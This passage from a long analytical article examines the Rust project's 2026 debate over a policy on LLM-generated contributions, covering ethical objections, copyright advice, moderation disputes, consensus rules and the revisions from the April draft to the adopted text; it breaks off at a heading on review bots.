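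Ralf Jung objected to the power of the few companies that can afford to build the models. They control who may use them and for what, which he called the exact opposite of free and open-source software. Guillaume Gomez of the rustdoc team described "a new kind of closed gardens", whose owners keep raising prices and cutting back free trials, which widens the gap between developers who can pay and those who cannot. Open-weight models would address part of Jung's objection, which is why he was willing to try AI review on the project's own machines. Gomez's point is the most directly relevant to Rust's daily work, and the policy partly addresses it by ensuring that nobody needs an LLM to contribute.

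Fon also estimated how much money was at stake. The Rust Foundation, the non-profit that supports the project, received $5.1 million in 2025. If each developer spends $30,000 a year of an employer's money on AI, 170 developers together spend as much as the Foundation received. Fon rounded this up to 200 and concluded that persuading so few people to use their AI budgets would send AI companies as much as the Foundation's whole income.

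The arithmetic is right, but it measures the industry's income, not the effect of a rule in Rust. An employee who may not contribute AI-generated code to the compiler can still spend the same AI budget at work. A ban would reduce that spending only if it changed what people did elsewhere, and nobody in the debate had evidence of how many people would follow Rust's example.

### Whether the project can stay neutral

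Cyborus04 objected to leaving the choice to individuals, arguing that a "live and let live" stance gives AI "a moral neutrality that it should not have". In Cyborus04's view, the project endorses AI by supporting developers who use it and implies that the resulting harm to people is acceptable, which Cyborus04 found disgusting.

Permitting something usually falls short of endorsing it. Rust keeps its code on GitHub without approving of everything GitHub's owner, Microsoft, does. But this distinction is not a sufficient defence if the wrong is serious enough. A company that let each manager decide whether to buy from suppliers who used forced labour could not call itself neutral. Cyborus04's argument therefore depends on how bad AI's harms are and how closely a contributor is involved in them. The two sides disagree about these questions, so the argument cannot persuade someone who weighs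 the harms as Matsakis does.

Ethical objections made compromise hard because people who share Cyborus04's view believe that allowing even some AI use makes the project complicit. Matsakis acknowledged that this position and his own wish to embrace AI left little room for each other. Diggsey predicted in the pull request that rules acceptable to people worried about code quality and reviewers' time probably would not satisfy people with ethical concerns.

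The pull request's own list of alternatives partly supported Cyborus04's position. It included avoiding "implicitly legitimizing the use of LLMs" as one advantage of having no policy. The drawbacks it listed were more distrust within the project, more work for moderators and no guidance for people who wanted to use an LLM responsibly.

Some people wanted the project to go much further than a ban on generated code. oli-obk reported that, as a moderator, they had been asked why they did not treat favourable remarks about AI as violations of the code of conduct. Under that standard, Matsakis would have violated the code by stating his opinion in public.

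David Wood argued the opposite in February. He thought that reasonable people would disagree about the moral objections, which he did not dismiss, and that the project should not take a side. He wanted Rust to be a "big tent" for people from different countries and cultures, who would need to tolerate differences on issues like this one. He warned that when a project takes a moral stance, some people quietly decide it is not for them, and nobody notices the loss. He still wanted Rust to speak plainly about the damage AI was doing to its maintainers and to respect each maintainer's decision about whether to engage with AI.

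Some of the people Wood worried about losing opposed LLMs. On 15 May, several people wrote under Fon's RFC that they would not contribute to a project that welcomed LLMs. One of them, olivia-fl, had made minor contributions and planned no more because Rust appeared to support LLMs, but would reconsider if it adopted Fon's stricter text. Another, who had been learning Rust for about seven months and had helped maintain a different language, would probably contribute under a strict policy but certainly not under a permissive one. These replies show that tolerating LLMs could also drive people away, but not how many contributors Rust would lose, because these people chose to comment and most had contributed little.

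Wood also hoped that AI companies would help pay Rust's maintainers, and he would accept their money despite the "valid objections" to the companies. This fits his view that the project should judge AI by how it affects the project's own work. Someone who agrees with Cyborus04 would see taking the money as deeper complicity.

### The "pragmatic framing" and the British English analogy

In April, a project member set out a fuller version of this position in the Rust Project's review thread. The member saw two starting points in the debate. People with an "ethical framing" believe using LLMs is wrong and start from a total ban, so they see each permitted use as a concession. People with a "pragmatic framing" start from the custom that contributors may use any tools they like, and they accept a restriction only if the project needs it to do its job, for example to protect the compiler's quality,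 keep code review sustainable or hold the community together.

The first draft was compatible with both framings, which the member expected to cause trouble. If somebody proposed relaxing a rule that experience had shown to be unnecessary, a colleague might see the proposal as a demand for yet another concession. Outsiders who assumed an ethical framing might take any permitted use as an endorsement of AI. The member therefore wanted the policy to explain that its restrictions were based on practical concerns.

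To show why moral grounds would not work, the member gave what they called a silly example. Suppose a contributor believes Rust has a moral duty to reject everything not written in British English, because British English is objectively correct, and others disagree. The project could debate who is right, which the member thought nobody wanted. Or it could side with the contributor, but that would mean prescribing a correct opinion, and each new conviction that became policy would alienate more people.

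The example shows that a sincere conviction is not enough to justify a rule, but it makes the moral case look weaker than it is. American spelling harms nobody, and the imaginary contributor's only argument is an appeal to a king. By contrast, tomassedovic and Fon pointed to emissions, polluted air and the use of other people's work without permission. Other members can examine those claims and decide how much they matter.

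Rust already has rules with a moral basis. Its code of conduct promises a welcoming environment regardless of disability, religion or gender identity, among other characteristics. Moderators can act against discrimination without showing that it harms the project's technical work. Even the member's alternative, that people with opposing convictions should treat each other with dignity and respect, is a moral principle.

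Rust's contributors broadly accept the code of conduct, but they disagree about LLMs. The member almost said this directly, suggesting that moral stances might have been a workable basis for policy ten years earlier, when Rust was much younger. By now, the member added, the project had valued contributors on both sides of almost any issue. The analogy therefore shows that Rust lacks the agreement it would need for a moral rule about AI, not that moral premises can never support a policy.

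When people disagree this deeply, practical reasons have the advantage that the project can test them. It can find out whether LLM-created changes exhaust reviewers or introduce bugs, and adjust its rules accordingly. But Cyborus04 couldn't judge from successful pull requests, however many there were, whether it was right to train the model.

The two kinds of reason are still hard to separate, because the member counted social cohesion among the project's practical needs. A moral disagreement becomes a practical problem if enough people leave over it. A strict pragmatist would have to take even the demand for British English seriously if half the compiler team threatened to resign over it. The same reasoning gives weight to the people who commented on Fon's RFC and to the AI users whom Matsakis feared losing, and it favours whichever group is more willing to leave.

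Nelson welcomed the comment as "the core of what makes this policy work" and added a section on motivation, adapted from wording by Matsakis. The version adopted in the Rust Project's policy states that there is no consensus on when AI use is acceptable and "likely never will be". It acknowledges that many people consider AI's effects on society and the climate severe enough to rule out any use. It bases the rules on values that both sides share, such as building a community of deep experts where everyone feels welcome and respected.

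### Two separate copyright questions

Participants in the debate often conflated two legal questions. One is whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission. The other is who, if anyone, owns what the models produce.

When Matsakis wrote his summary, American courts were considering several lawsuits over whether training AI models counts as fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. Publishers and AI companies had made agreements, many private, and the European Union's AI Act was beginning to require companies to disclose where their training data came from. The Rust project does not train these models, so the legality of training mainly concerns the companies that do. Copyright becomes a concern for Rust if a model reproduces somebody's protected code and a contributor submits it.

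The second question worried apiraino and Ubiratan Soares. apiraino wrote that open-source projects were assuming good faith and hoping for the best while the copyright issues hung over them like "a huge Sword of Damocles". Soares, who stressed that he was not a lawyer, thought the more AI contributions a project accepted, the greater the risk that it could no longer enforce its licence terms, such as the requirement to credit authors. He thought any contribution the project could not prove was written by a human might eventually become a problem.

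The Rust project's directors asked the Rust Foundation's lawyers about accepting LLM-generated code, and the lawyers had no significant concerns. According to Matsakis's summary, some courts had found that AI-generated code has no copyright, and others would probably agree. Rust could redistribute such code because nobody would own it. A person who added original expression would own that addition and could license it to Rust like any other contribution.

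The lawyers also accepted that an LLM can reproduce code from its training data, especially short passages, but said that the lawsuits so far had not shown this to be a significant problem. Such passages are often too short or too unoriginal for copyright to protect. This part of the advice matters most to Rust, because somebody else may own the code a model copies, even though the model cannot own its output.

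The advice addresses apiraino's worry better than Soares's, because it explains why Rust may distribute generated code but not whether Rust could enforce its licence. Suppose an LLM writes a whole function in the standard library, and a company copies only that function without the notice that Rust's licence requires. If nobody owns the function, Rust probably has no copyright claim. If the company also copies the surrounding handwritten code, the licence still applies to that code.

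Rust would lose little in the first case, since its licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, already let companies use the code in proprietary products. A project such as the Linux kernel could lose more, because its licence requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. Fon, who opposed LLMs on ethical grounds, agreed that generated code would probably cause Rust no legal trouble.

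The Rust Foundation's *Internal AI Usage Policy* is consistent with this advice. It allows AI to help write and refactor code, subject to human review and compliance with licensing.

These legal arguments rest mainly on American law. The description of jyn514's pull request noted that US lawyers had given only initial confirmation and that the project still needed to ask lawyers in the EU and elsewhere. Fon's RFC cited a 2023 Czech ruling that a user who had written a detailed prompt for an image was not its author. The ruling is consistent with the American advice on ownership, but it is one national court's decision about an image and does not address code that a model has copied. In June, a commenter on the pull request wrote that European law protects only original human creations, but that how much machine assistance it allows is debatable. The adopted policy does not mention an answer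 from European lawyers.

### Why the pull request ruled these subjects out

Nelson's pull request originally told people that no comment might mention any of four subjects:

- the long-term social or economic impact of LLMs
- their environmental impact
- the copyright status of their output
- moral judgements about people who use them

Nelson asked the moderation team to help enforce the list. He explained that the long argument on Zulip had produced no consensus and that rust-lang/rust needed rules however the argument ended. The teams wanted concrete improvements to the text. A later version of the description called the four subjects "off topic for this PR specifically" and said they were important but belonged elsewhere.

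Limiting the discussion made sense for the task, because rewording a rule about review bots could not resolve an objection to data centres. Copyright bears directly on whether Rust can accept generated code at all, so the better reason for excluding it was that contributors could not settle the legal question by arguing, and the project was already consulting lawyers.

But the earlier discussion had taken place mostly in private channels. Outsiders who opened the pull request saw a public decision about AI and a list of objections they were not allowed to make, but not the months of argument that had led to the decision. Fon's RFC did discuss ethics in public, though Fon, too, asked people not to simply state their views on LLMs or debate other people's.

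### The reaction in May 2026

On 15 May, Drew DeVault posted the original list of forbidden subjects and the sentence about the moderators on a personal website, with a link and no comment. The list also spread on the fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers, where athena's *tell me you’re a coward without telling me* quoted the same lines and started a thread that grew to 161 posts by 83 people. In one reply, su_liam asked what the point was of working out a policy without discussing its social, economic, environmental or ethical effects. *Rust Language Model Usage Policy (Suggested)*, by a writer also called Athena (2026), proposed replacing the draft with a policy meant to be concise and easy to understand.

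Many newcomers then came to the pull request. On 16 May, Fon complained that people in various places had quoted it uncritically and out of context, although the thread was mainly for team members. Fon wanted tighter restrictions on LLMs than almost anyone else involved, but supported the draft and asked people to stop arguing about whether it should cover ethics. Reviewers had no idea what to do with LLM contributions, and Fon thought any guidance was better than that confusion.

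The next day, astrojuanlu challenged an earlier question in the thread about whether critics would rather have no Rust project than one that used LLMs. Astrojuanlu pointed out that Rust had thrived for more than a decade before LLMs and was the most loved and most wanted language in Stack Overflow's 2022 survey. So the question, astrojuanlu argued, was either a false choice or a sign that Rust's leaders feared a full ban would destroy the language. If they did fear that, the community deserved a better explanation.

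ChayimFriedman2 replied that Rust would survive without whatever productivity LLMs might bring, but could die if the project split over LLMs or if careless AI-generated pull requests burned out its maintainers, and that neither danger had existed before LLMs. This is a good reason to adopt some policy quickly, but not necessarily one that allows generated code, since a ban might also protect maintainers from burnout. The danger of a split counts against a ban only if a ban would drive away more people than a compromise would, or people who are harder to replace, and neither participant in this exchange offered figures.

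Later that day, apiraino asked one commenter, who had been urging several projects to ban AI, to consider whether their conduct was constructive. The moderators then locked the thread again. Some people objected that the policy ignored ethics and the environment. apiraino told them that the project heard and understood them, but that leaving these subjects out was "not negotiable". Copyright, which apiraino had warned about in February, was also on the list of excluded subjects.

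Nelson reopened the thread on 24 May, after the RustWeek conference. According to jyn514's pull request, the lock had also kept Josh Triplett, one of the people negotiating the text, from filing a formal objection.

The public record contains little about harassment. Fon wrote on 16 May that sharing quotations had led to "truly horrendous stuff" the day before, but deliberately did not say what happened or who was involved, for fear of making matters worse. Fon also found that GitHub had hidden a comment on the RFC, apparently after somebody reported it directly to the company, and that Rust's moderators could not restore it.

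Nelson was still worried in June, when contributors discussed whether to record LLM use permanently in the code's history. Nelson feared that outsiders might search that history years later for people to harass. Moderators can lock a pull request, but Nelson did not think GitHub gave them any similar control over comments on individual commits. The adopted policy forbids harassing a contributor for using an LLM.

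Fon's RFC remained open as a place to make the ethical case, but on 11 June the Leadership Council took it off its list of matters to discuss because there was nothing concrete to decide. The RFC could return to the list once the teams had dealt with the rust-lang/rust policy and somebody had a specific request for the Council.

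## Why did the project choose neither a full ban nor one policy for all its repositories?

The people drafting the policy did not expect the Rust project to agree on either a full ban or a project-wide rule. In April, jyn514 listed a reason against each of three alternatives to the draft: a project-wide rule, a total ban, and a slightly stricter version of the draft. By June the list had grown to six alternatives, now including a more lenient rule, separate standards for members and newcomers, and no policy at all. Some of the reasons are based on experience, while others are guesses about how people would behave.

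### The alternatives the pull request rejected

jyn514 argued against a full ban, writing that agreement seemed unlikely and that attempting one would "cause many people to leave the project". Months of argument on Zulip support the claim that agreement was unlikely, but jyn514 gave no figures for the predicted departures.

Some testimony supports the prediction that a full ban would make many people leave. In the first version of the project-wide RFC, clarfonthey, who opposes LLMs, wrote that several team members felt a complete ban would exclude them, and that many LLM users, including team members, had indicated they might keep using the tools without disclosing it. But clarfonthey reported that several members felt this way, not many, and members who use LLMs in secret would still be in the project. This account makes concealment look at least as likely as departure. The prediction also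 leaves out the people who told clarfonthey they would avoid a project that welcomed LLMs.

The slightly stricter version would have dropped the exemption for trivial changes. This would have made the rules simpler, but jyn514 objected that someone who meant to follow them, but had let an LLM fill in one obvious line, would have to abandon the pull request, rewrite it from scratch or tell a "white lie". The objection is strong because code editors now offer such completions all the time.

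A more lenient policy would have allowed "responsible and appropriate" use. Its supporters usually meant that authors should review their own work and reviewers should judge it like any other change. jyn514 objected that this ignores the damage done by work that merely "feels" LLM-generated, and that people would argue over the meaning of "responsible" every time a moderator acted. The project's experience supports both points. Readers had dismissed the March blog post as slop despite the hours of work behind it, and the compiler team's earlier rule, which relied on reviewers' discretion, had been enforced inconsistently. Still, LLVM and the Linux kernel allow AI-written code under human supervision, so a rule of this kind can work for a large project.

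Separate standards for members and newcomers would have made moderation much easier and left room for experiments. jyn514 objected mostly on grounds of fairness, arguing that such rules would strengthen the existing hierarchy, widen the gap between authors and reviewers, and seem unfriendly to newcomers. The teams did not avoid such distinctions entirely. According to Nelson's summary of the adopted policy, an LLM may generate soundness-critical changes only for an author who is already an expert in that area, which rules out most newcomers. The policy strongly discourages this even for experts.

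The best-supported reason for not adopting a project-wide rule is that members had tried to write one for over a month and failed. jyn514 called agreement "nigh-impossible" and described the narrower policy as a way of cutting their losses. The drafters also considered a policy less urgent for the tools in other repositories, which did not have the same moderation problems. They still recognized that with a single rule, contributors would know what to expect everywhere, and the project could later move a tool into rust-lang/rust without changing the rules for the people working on it.

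These are reasons to delay a project-wide policy more than objections to having one. In August, Nelson still wanted one to cover chats, forums, public communications and repositories without their own rules.

Having no policy would have saved everyone a great deal of time, but jyn514 warned that it would make the assignment of reviewers "even more of a dice roll", since the fate of a pull request would depend on who received it. Nelson later added that the project already had rules of a sort in the moderators' unofficial notes, so the choice was whether to publish rules it would stand by.

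### What did most members want?

Clar Fon said that most members favoured a total ban. If so, most members would have preferred a stricter policy than the compromise the project adopted. In the RFC, Fon (clarfonthey) made the weaker claim that "a large portion of the team have serious concerns" about LLM use. People can have serious concerns without wanting a ban. Niko Matsakis, for example, had serious concerns but still wanted Rust to embrace AI.

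Outsiders cannot check either claim, because most of the discussion took place in channels open only to members. The moderation team acknowledged this in the RFC's thread in May. It wrote that the discussion had too many messages to follow easily even with that restriction, that it had no other venue to offer the public, and that it was looking for ways to let more people at least read the discussion.

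The poll of maintainers and recent contributors that Matsakis requested would have helped, but the project does not appear to have published one. The data that Nelson hoped in August to gather will show how the experiment is going, but not what members want. The Leadership Council surveys project members every year, but the survey is about the Council itself. Huss (2026), in *Leadership Council update*, reported in July that this year's survey had just begun.

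The approvals in the pull request don't show which policy members preferred, since a member who wanted a ban and one who wanted no restrictions could both approve a text they found acceptable. The people who responded to Fon's RFC aren't a representative sample either, because they chose to comment and many had contributed little or nothing to Rust.

Even a good poll might not have settled the matter, because members who prefer a rule may not be willing to leave over it. Suppose 60 of a project's 100 members prefer a ban. Without one, 5 of those 60 would leave, and with one, 20 of the other 40 would. The project would keep more people without the ban, even though most members want it. With other numbers, the opposite could be true. A useful survey would therefore have to ask members which rule they prefer, which rules they could accept, and what they would do if they lost. The first answer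 is the easiest to trust, because people who threaten to leave may be trying to influence the outcome.

### Clar Fon's project-wide RFC

Fon opened RFC 3959 on 4 May to try to succeed where the earlier talks had failed. It was meant to replace two previous RFCs on the subject without holding up the rust-lang/rust policy, because Fon wanted reviewers to have some rules as soon as possible.

The first version followed a principle that clarfonthey called "honesty over purity". Contributors had to disclose nontrivial LLM use, ideally in detail, and maintainers had broad authority to decide how much of it to accept. Each team could write its own rules, with extra limits in spaces that teams share. Honest contributors risked only having their contributions rejected, while repeatedly lying about LLM use broke the code of conduct. Slop, which clarfonthey defined as LLM output submitted with minimal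 human intervention, counted as spam. Reviewers could also reject code that its author did not fully understand, even if the author had clearly put in effort.

The RFC always allowed trivial LLM use and did not require authors to disclose it. Fon counted a use as trivial if the LLM had no creative input and a person's work would have looked the same. Examples were spell-checking, copy-editing, completing syntax, and boilerplate with only one sensible form. The RFC was more lenient about disclosure than the policy the five teams adopted, which requires authors to disclose even trivial changes made by an LLM.

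Fon's own views were much stricter than this first version. Fon told a critic, lumi-me-not, that a low bar seemed most likely to win acceptance, and that putting the ethical arguments on record would make it easier to tighten the rules later. lumi-me-not thought disclosure missed the point, because someone who steals a bag of chips and then says so has only admitted guilt. lumi-me-not also feared that once the project adopted a weak policy, few people would have the energy to strengthen it.

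On 14 May, after the news about the Colossus data centre, Fon added a ban on nontrivial use, which took away most of the maintainers' discretion. The purpose of disclosure changed to letting contributors show that an LLM had not shaped the result. In the summary that clarfonthey revised on 26 May, reviewers reject a contribution with disclosed nontrivial use but take no further action, and people who make an earnest effort to use LLMs less deserve praise even if they have not stopped.

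The change pleased people who wanted a ban but made agreement less likely. Diggsey, who thought ethics had no place in the policy, had called the rules in the first version "a good compromise". Diggsey objected that the justification stated disputed claims as facts and read like an essay on Fon's personal beliefs. Fon answered that any proposal reflects its author's opinions, and that many people needed a lot of convincing. The RFC eventually ran to more than 700 lines, most of them justification.

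Fon doubted that LLMs could reason logically, even with formal tools. One commenter replied that models had gone from failing grade-school word problems to solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some with machine-checkable proofs. A rule based on what models cannot do needs frequent revision as they improve. Fon's objections to pollution and to the use of people's work without permission do not depend on what models can do.

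The most detailed objection came from ahicks92, a blind programmer who had spent about six months on a change to how the compiler orders the fields of a data structure. In clarfonthey's thread, ahicks92 described a friend with no coding experience who had used Claude to make three games accessible to blind players since about Christmas. ahicks92 argued that harm alone cannot justify a ban, because cars and long showers do harm too, and that anyone who calls LLMs ineffective must show it for compilers specifically. ahicks92 also thought it unfair for a committed opponent of LLMs to write the policy for everyone, and said a ban would discourage them from contributing and from using Rust for new projects.

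Fon took the point about accessibility seriously. Dictation and text-to-speech tools would stay exempt, and Fon thought blind programmers had every right to build accessibility tools with LLMs. But Rust would still reject nontrivial generated code from them. olivia-fl pointed out that this would include a generated pull request that made Rust's error messages easier to use with a screen reader. Fon accepted that some people would be "unable or unwilling to contribute" as a result and called this a significant drawback. Fon wanted programmers to build better accessibility tools without LLMs, which may be right in the long run but does not help someone who needs a tool now.

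olivia-fl had first wanted contributors to disclose even trivial use, then saw a problem with this. If most people who report such use rely on it for accessibility, a disclosure tells everyone that the author is probably disabled. The same worry applies to the adopted policy, although its authors do not ask contributors why they used an LLM.

TC put the RFC on the Leadership Council's list for discussion on 8 May, which surprised Fon. On 26 May, Fon asked members of the Council what they would want changed. The Council dropped the RFC from its list in June and named two obstacles. The August policy removed one of them. The Council also wanted a specific request, but there is no public sign that anyone has since made one, or that the Council has accepted or rejected the RFC.

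### How consensus rules shaped the outcome

Rust's approval rules make it hard for a majority to impose its view. By Fon's tally, a proposal needed approval from 11 of the 13 people on the compiler team. A ban could have had the support of 27 of the 30 people involved and still failed if the other three were all on that team. A single person could also have held it up with a formal concern. So even if Fon was right about what most members wanted, majority support would not have been enough to pass a ban. A proposal to allow generated code freely would have faced the same obstacle.

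A project-wide policy would need fewer approvals. Fon expected the Leadership Council to decide on the RFC, and five of its seven representatives would be enough because two may be absent. But any of the seven could raise a concern, and the Council's charter discourages it from overruling a team. The Rust Project's list of representatives in late November included oli-obk, who firmly opposes LLMs, and kobzol and Pete LeVasseur, who both use AI agents. Disagreement between members is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of approvals required.

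If no proposal wins approval, the existing arrangement continues. Before August, people could submit generated code and reviewers could refuse it case by case. Neither side liked this, but it was worse for people who wanted a ban, because generated pull requests kept arriving during the debate. They therefore had a strong reason to accept less than they wanted, which helps explain why Fon supported Nelson's draft. People who used LLMs also had a reason to settle, since reviewers could close their pull requests without a published rule.

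Adopting the policy changed which side benefits from a deadlock. The restrictions now stay in force unless the teams agree to change them, so people who want to use LLMs more freely need their opponents' consent. Those who want a complete ban are no better off, as lumi-me-not feared. Amending the policy takes far fewer approvals than adopting it did, but one unresolved concern can still stop a change.

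This protects members from rules they could not accept, which matters a good deal in a volunteer project, but it also slows decisions. Nearly four months passed between Nelson's first draft and the announcement, and ahicks92 had warned in May that a new model might make the arguments about quality obsolete before any policy passed.

### A committee for LLM policy

oli-obk, who represents the moderation team on the Council, proposed to avoid these large votes by giving the Council's authority over LLM policy to a committee of four or five people. According to the Rust Project, the members would need the trust of both the Council and the wider project, and the ability to make progress together despite their disagreements. They should also be able to keep up with the AI industry without constantly changing the rules.

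A small committee can revise a text faster than 30 people can. It could also write the project-wide rules that no existing team has the authority to write. The case for a committee is weaker on who should decide. If it works by consensus, each member has a veto, and people chosen for their opposing views may repeat the old deadlock. If it decides by majority, the choice of its members could settle the policy in advance. Giving each main view a seat also wouldn't reflect how many people hold it. If Fon was right that most project members wanted a ban, such a committee would give the minority more weight than its share of the membership, although that may be what makes the committee's decisions acceptable to everyone.

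The Council seems to have formed an LLM committee in the autumn. Huss's July report on the Council's work mentions a new team to document how the project operates, but no LLM committee. In August, Nelson wrote that the Council was still considering one. None of the 124 active teams listed in the Rust Project's *All Rust Teams* on 20 August was responsible for LLM policy. By late November, the Rust Project listed an "LLM policy team" under the Council, made up of maintainers the Council had selected.

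That one-line description leaves the team's powers unclear. If the Council has given it the authority that oli-obk proposed, its rules will override the August policy without another vote by the five teams. If the team can only recommend changes, the five teams must still approve them.

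## How did the first draft's ban on AI-written code become a conditional permission?

Nelson's draft of 17 April 2026 banned LLM-written code unless the change was trivial, and contributors had to type out even trivial suggestions themselves. The adopted policy permits LLM-written code under five conditions. The draft, which appears in the Rust project's review thread, also differs from the Rust Project's final text in other ways:

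| Subject | Draft of 17 April | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Nontrivial LLM-created code | Banned | Allowed under five conditions, with disclosure |
| Trivial suggestions from an LLM | Allowed with disclosure, if the contributor typed them out | Allowed with disclosure |
| Pull requests with only trivial changes | Refused | Allowed, with advice to be cautious |
| Studying an LLM's solution, then writing one's own | Disclosure required, and reviewers could ask for the prompts | Allowed without disclosure |
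| Changing the rules | No procedure | Two approvals and no concerns from each ratifying team |

Some changes made the rules stricter. The adopted text adds the circuit breaker, explicitly forbids LLM-written safety comments, and bans procedures that require an LLM.

### The rule about typing

Under the draft, if a contributor asked an LLM a research question and received a small change they had not asked for, they could use it if nobody could sensibly write it another way. They had to type the change themselves and could not give the LLM write access to the source code.

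Josh Triplett of the libs team expected people to ask why they had to retype an LLM's output. Triplett proposed explaining in the Rust project's draft that people who let an LLM edit files directly easily drift towards less and less trivial changes. Nelson did not want a moderation policy to include the reason for each rule. Another member then asked what retyping achieved, since a change was either trivial or not, and Nelson removed the retyping requirement.

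Triplett's point about drift is plausible, but the rule was a poor remedy. A reviewer cannot tell from a pull request who typed the code, and a contributor can retype a long function as easily as a short one.

The same member objected to the rule against pull requests that contain only trivial changes. The project accepts such changes all the time, for example when someone renames a confusing data structure. Nelson reworded that rule as well.

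### How one objection led to the experiment

The ban on nontrivial code met its most important objection from a member of the compiler team, who found it too restrictive to let pass without considering a formal concern. The member was happy to ban generated code that nobody had asked for. But in the Rust project's thread, the member proposed allowing LLM-generated code under three conditions:

- A particular reviewer has agreed beforehand to review it. An author could not open a pull request and hope that a reviewer who liked LLMs would pick it up.
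- The author has reviewed the code, and the reviewer commits to understanding it well enough that they could easily have written it.
- The change is not critical. The member's examples were tools outside the compiler, diagnostics, and code behind a feature gate, which keeps unfinished features away from ordinary users.

The member argued that these conditions would spare unwilling reviewers, keep quality high and limit the damage from mistakes. Another commenter added that the code should be well tested, because LLMs make tests much easier to write. A member welcomed this as a standard that the project wants for all contributions but does not always meet. Someone else suggested letting teams or individual maintainers run experiments, whose results could later justify relaxing a rule. The adopted policy combines these ideas by permitting some generated code and treating the permission as a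 way to collect evidence.

The power to block a decision usually protects the status quo, but here it helped people who wanted to use LLMs, because Nelson needed the approving teams to have no outstanding concerns and so had a strong reason to accommodate the objector.

By 13 May the text allowed "solicited, non-critical, high-quality, well-tested, and well-reviewed" code. Jack Huey, probably the member who had objected in April, replied in jyn514's pull request that this did not yet resolve the concern. The wording only discouraged people from using an LLM before talking to a reviewer, and Huey thought skipping this step should be grounds for instant rejection. The reviewer who agreed also had to do the review.

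But Huey wanted reviewers to have more freedom. The version under discussion involved notifying a whole team before merging generated code, which Huey saw as a failure to trust the reviewer. Huey also disagreed with some of its examples of changes that affect soundness. Rather than discourage delicate changes, Huey would have asked authors and reviewers to examine them more closely.

The adopted text follows Huey on most of these points. It requires prior agreement, and the person who agrees must also do the review. All generated pull requests appear in a private channel, but the Rust Project specifies that the channel's members are not additional gatekeepers. The limit on soundness-critical changes still applies to outsiders, but members of the organisation are exempt. The original objector's examples were only partly adopted. The policy does not list feature gates among its examples of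 safe areas, and it allows an LLM to help with the logic of a diagnostic but not to write its message.

On 14 May, Niko Matsakis wrote in jyn514's pull request that he broadly liked the policy but found it bewildering. He called the list of conditions "overkill and kind of insulting", because it implied that team members could not be trusted to review code, and he expected it to age poorly. He would instead have allowed private use, banned published LLM output with specific exceptions, and offered an opt-in programme for working with a willing reviewer.

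His criticism applies better to experienced reviewers than to the project as a whole. A trusted reviewer can still miss a soundness bug, and with an explicit limit, newcomers know which tasks to avoid before they spend time on them. The exemption for members addresses part of his objection. The adopted text also uses his simpler description of private use.

In jyn514's pull request, TC pointed out that the word "solicited" suggests that the reviewer had asked the author to generate the change, when either of them could start the conversation. He proposed "agreed-upon". Huey wanted the replacement to show that the agreement came first, so that nobody would pass an unwanted pull request from reviewer to reviewer. TC offered "prearranged", and Nelson chose "pre-arranged".

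### Learning from an LLM's solution

The April draft required contributors to disclose when they had asked an LLM to solve a problem, studied the answer and then written a new solution from scratch. On 14 May TC proposed dropping this requirement. He argued in jyn514's pull request that nobody else would ever see the LLM's examples, that months might pass before the contributor wrote anything, and that the project did not ask which books or papers an author had read. It already let people ask an LLM about the code without disclosing it, although a wrong answer could mislead them just as badly.

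Clar Fon compared the practice to reading a friend's paper before writing one's own. Fon also mentioned programmers who refuse to read leaked code when recreating a program independently, because knowing how the original works could compromise the result. Fon wanted contributors to disclose when an LLM had been involved, so that nobody would have to investigate how much it had influenced them.

Nelson sided with TC. Their position is stronger if disclosure is meant to tell reviewers what they are reading, since the submitted code is the contributor's own. Fon's comparison would matter more if the project wanted to keep all LLM influence out of its code, but the draft already allowed too much private use of LLMs for that to be the goal.

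### Disclosure on draft pull requests

TC also proposed exempting experimental pull requests that exist only to run the project's testing services. TC had in mind edition testing and language research, neither of which produces code for merging. An edition is a version of the language that programs opt into, which lets Rust make changes that would otherwise break existing code. Nelson added the exemption because the policy had never been meant to forbid these pull requests. Fon objected in jyn514's pull request that the test runs are expensive and that people can easily generate code for them, so they should test only code that the project could merge. kennytm replied that a trusted member must approve each run, and that people legitimately use throwaway changes to gather statistics or test the project's automation.

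On 17 May Triplett accepted the exemption but registered a formal concern about disclosure. Developers sometimes build on other people's drafts or revive abandoned ones. In jyn514's pull request, Triplett argued that without disclosure, a developer doing this could unknowingly submit LLM-written code and break the policy, whether or not the original author had intended to merge the draft. Triplett added that asking every author whether they had used an LLM would defeat part of the policy's purpose.

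TC thought the approving teams had no authority over drafts that did not ask for their review. He added that people might borrow code from anywhere, not only from drafts in rust-lang/rust, and that authors often open drafts without any description. He was more willing to require disclosure from people who planned to ask for a review later. Huey also strongly disagreed with Triplett, arguing that disclosure has disadvantages as well as advantages and was not intended for code that nobody was meant to review.

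Nelson suggested treating LLM use like a software licence, which a developer checks before copying someone else's code. If the original author did not reply, the project would assume an LLM had written the code and apply the experiment's conditions. Fon proposed that the policy suggest disclosure without requiring it.

The final rule is close to Fon's proposal, since it only recommends disclosure while a pull request is marked as experimental. It also keeps TC's distinction between intentions. A developer can write `r? ghost` to keep the bot from assigning a reviewer. Disclosure is optional if they do this for a test that nobody will review, but required if they are looking for a reviewer. This reduces Triplett's problem but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody can copy an undisclosed experiment before its author changes the marking.

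### What counts as a trivial change

The draft borrowed its definition of "trivial" from copyright law. A change was trivial if it fell below the threshold of originality that copyright protection requires. A commenter called xtqqczze spotted a circularity in this definition. In jyn514's pull request, xtqqczze reasoned as follows:

1. The policy treats work below the threshold as trivial.
2. Copyright protects only human creativity, so all LLM output falls below the threshold.
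3. All LLM output is therefore trivial, including a whole new compiler pass.

Nobody wanted that result. Fon had read "originality" more loosely, as a test of whether something was unique and substantial, and trusted the moderators to understand what it meant. But Fon searched the other projects' policies listed in the pull request, found no use of the word, and agreed that xtqqczze's argument was compelling. Under the adopted text, the test is instead whether there was any substantially different way to write the change. The text mentions the threshold only as background, along with an American ruling that Google's copying of Oracle's API declarations was fair use.

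The vague definition also made it hard to apply the rules to editor autocompletion. On 16 May, TC noted that the policy didn't mention autocompletion, although editors could now fill in whole functions and files. TC added that people tended not to think of this as LLM use. Another member, however, had concluded from the same text that the policy usually allows completions, because they rarely contain anything original. Fon gave the example of implementing `Iterator`, Rust's standard interface for stepping through a series of values, for a reference to an existing iterator, which takes a lot of code but almost no thought. Another commenter had seen completion tools write entire tests of doubtful quality.

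TC replied in jyn514's pull request that contributors should not have to make a "quasi-legal determination" before pressing a key. He said that if the teams thought autocompletion was acceptable, they should write that down, with any exceptions. The policy explicitly treats completions like any other LLM output and describes most as trivial, so contributors must still judge the larger ones themselves.

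### Consent to review bots

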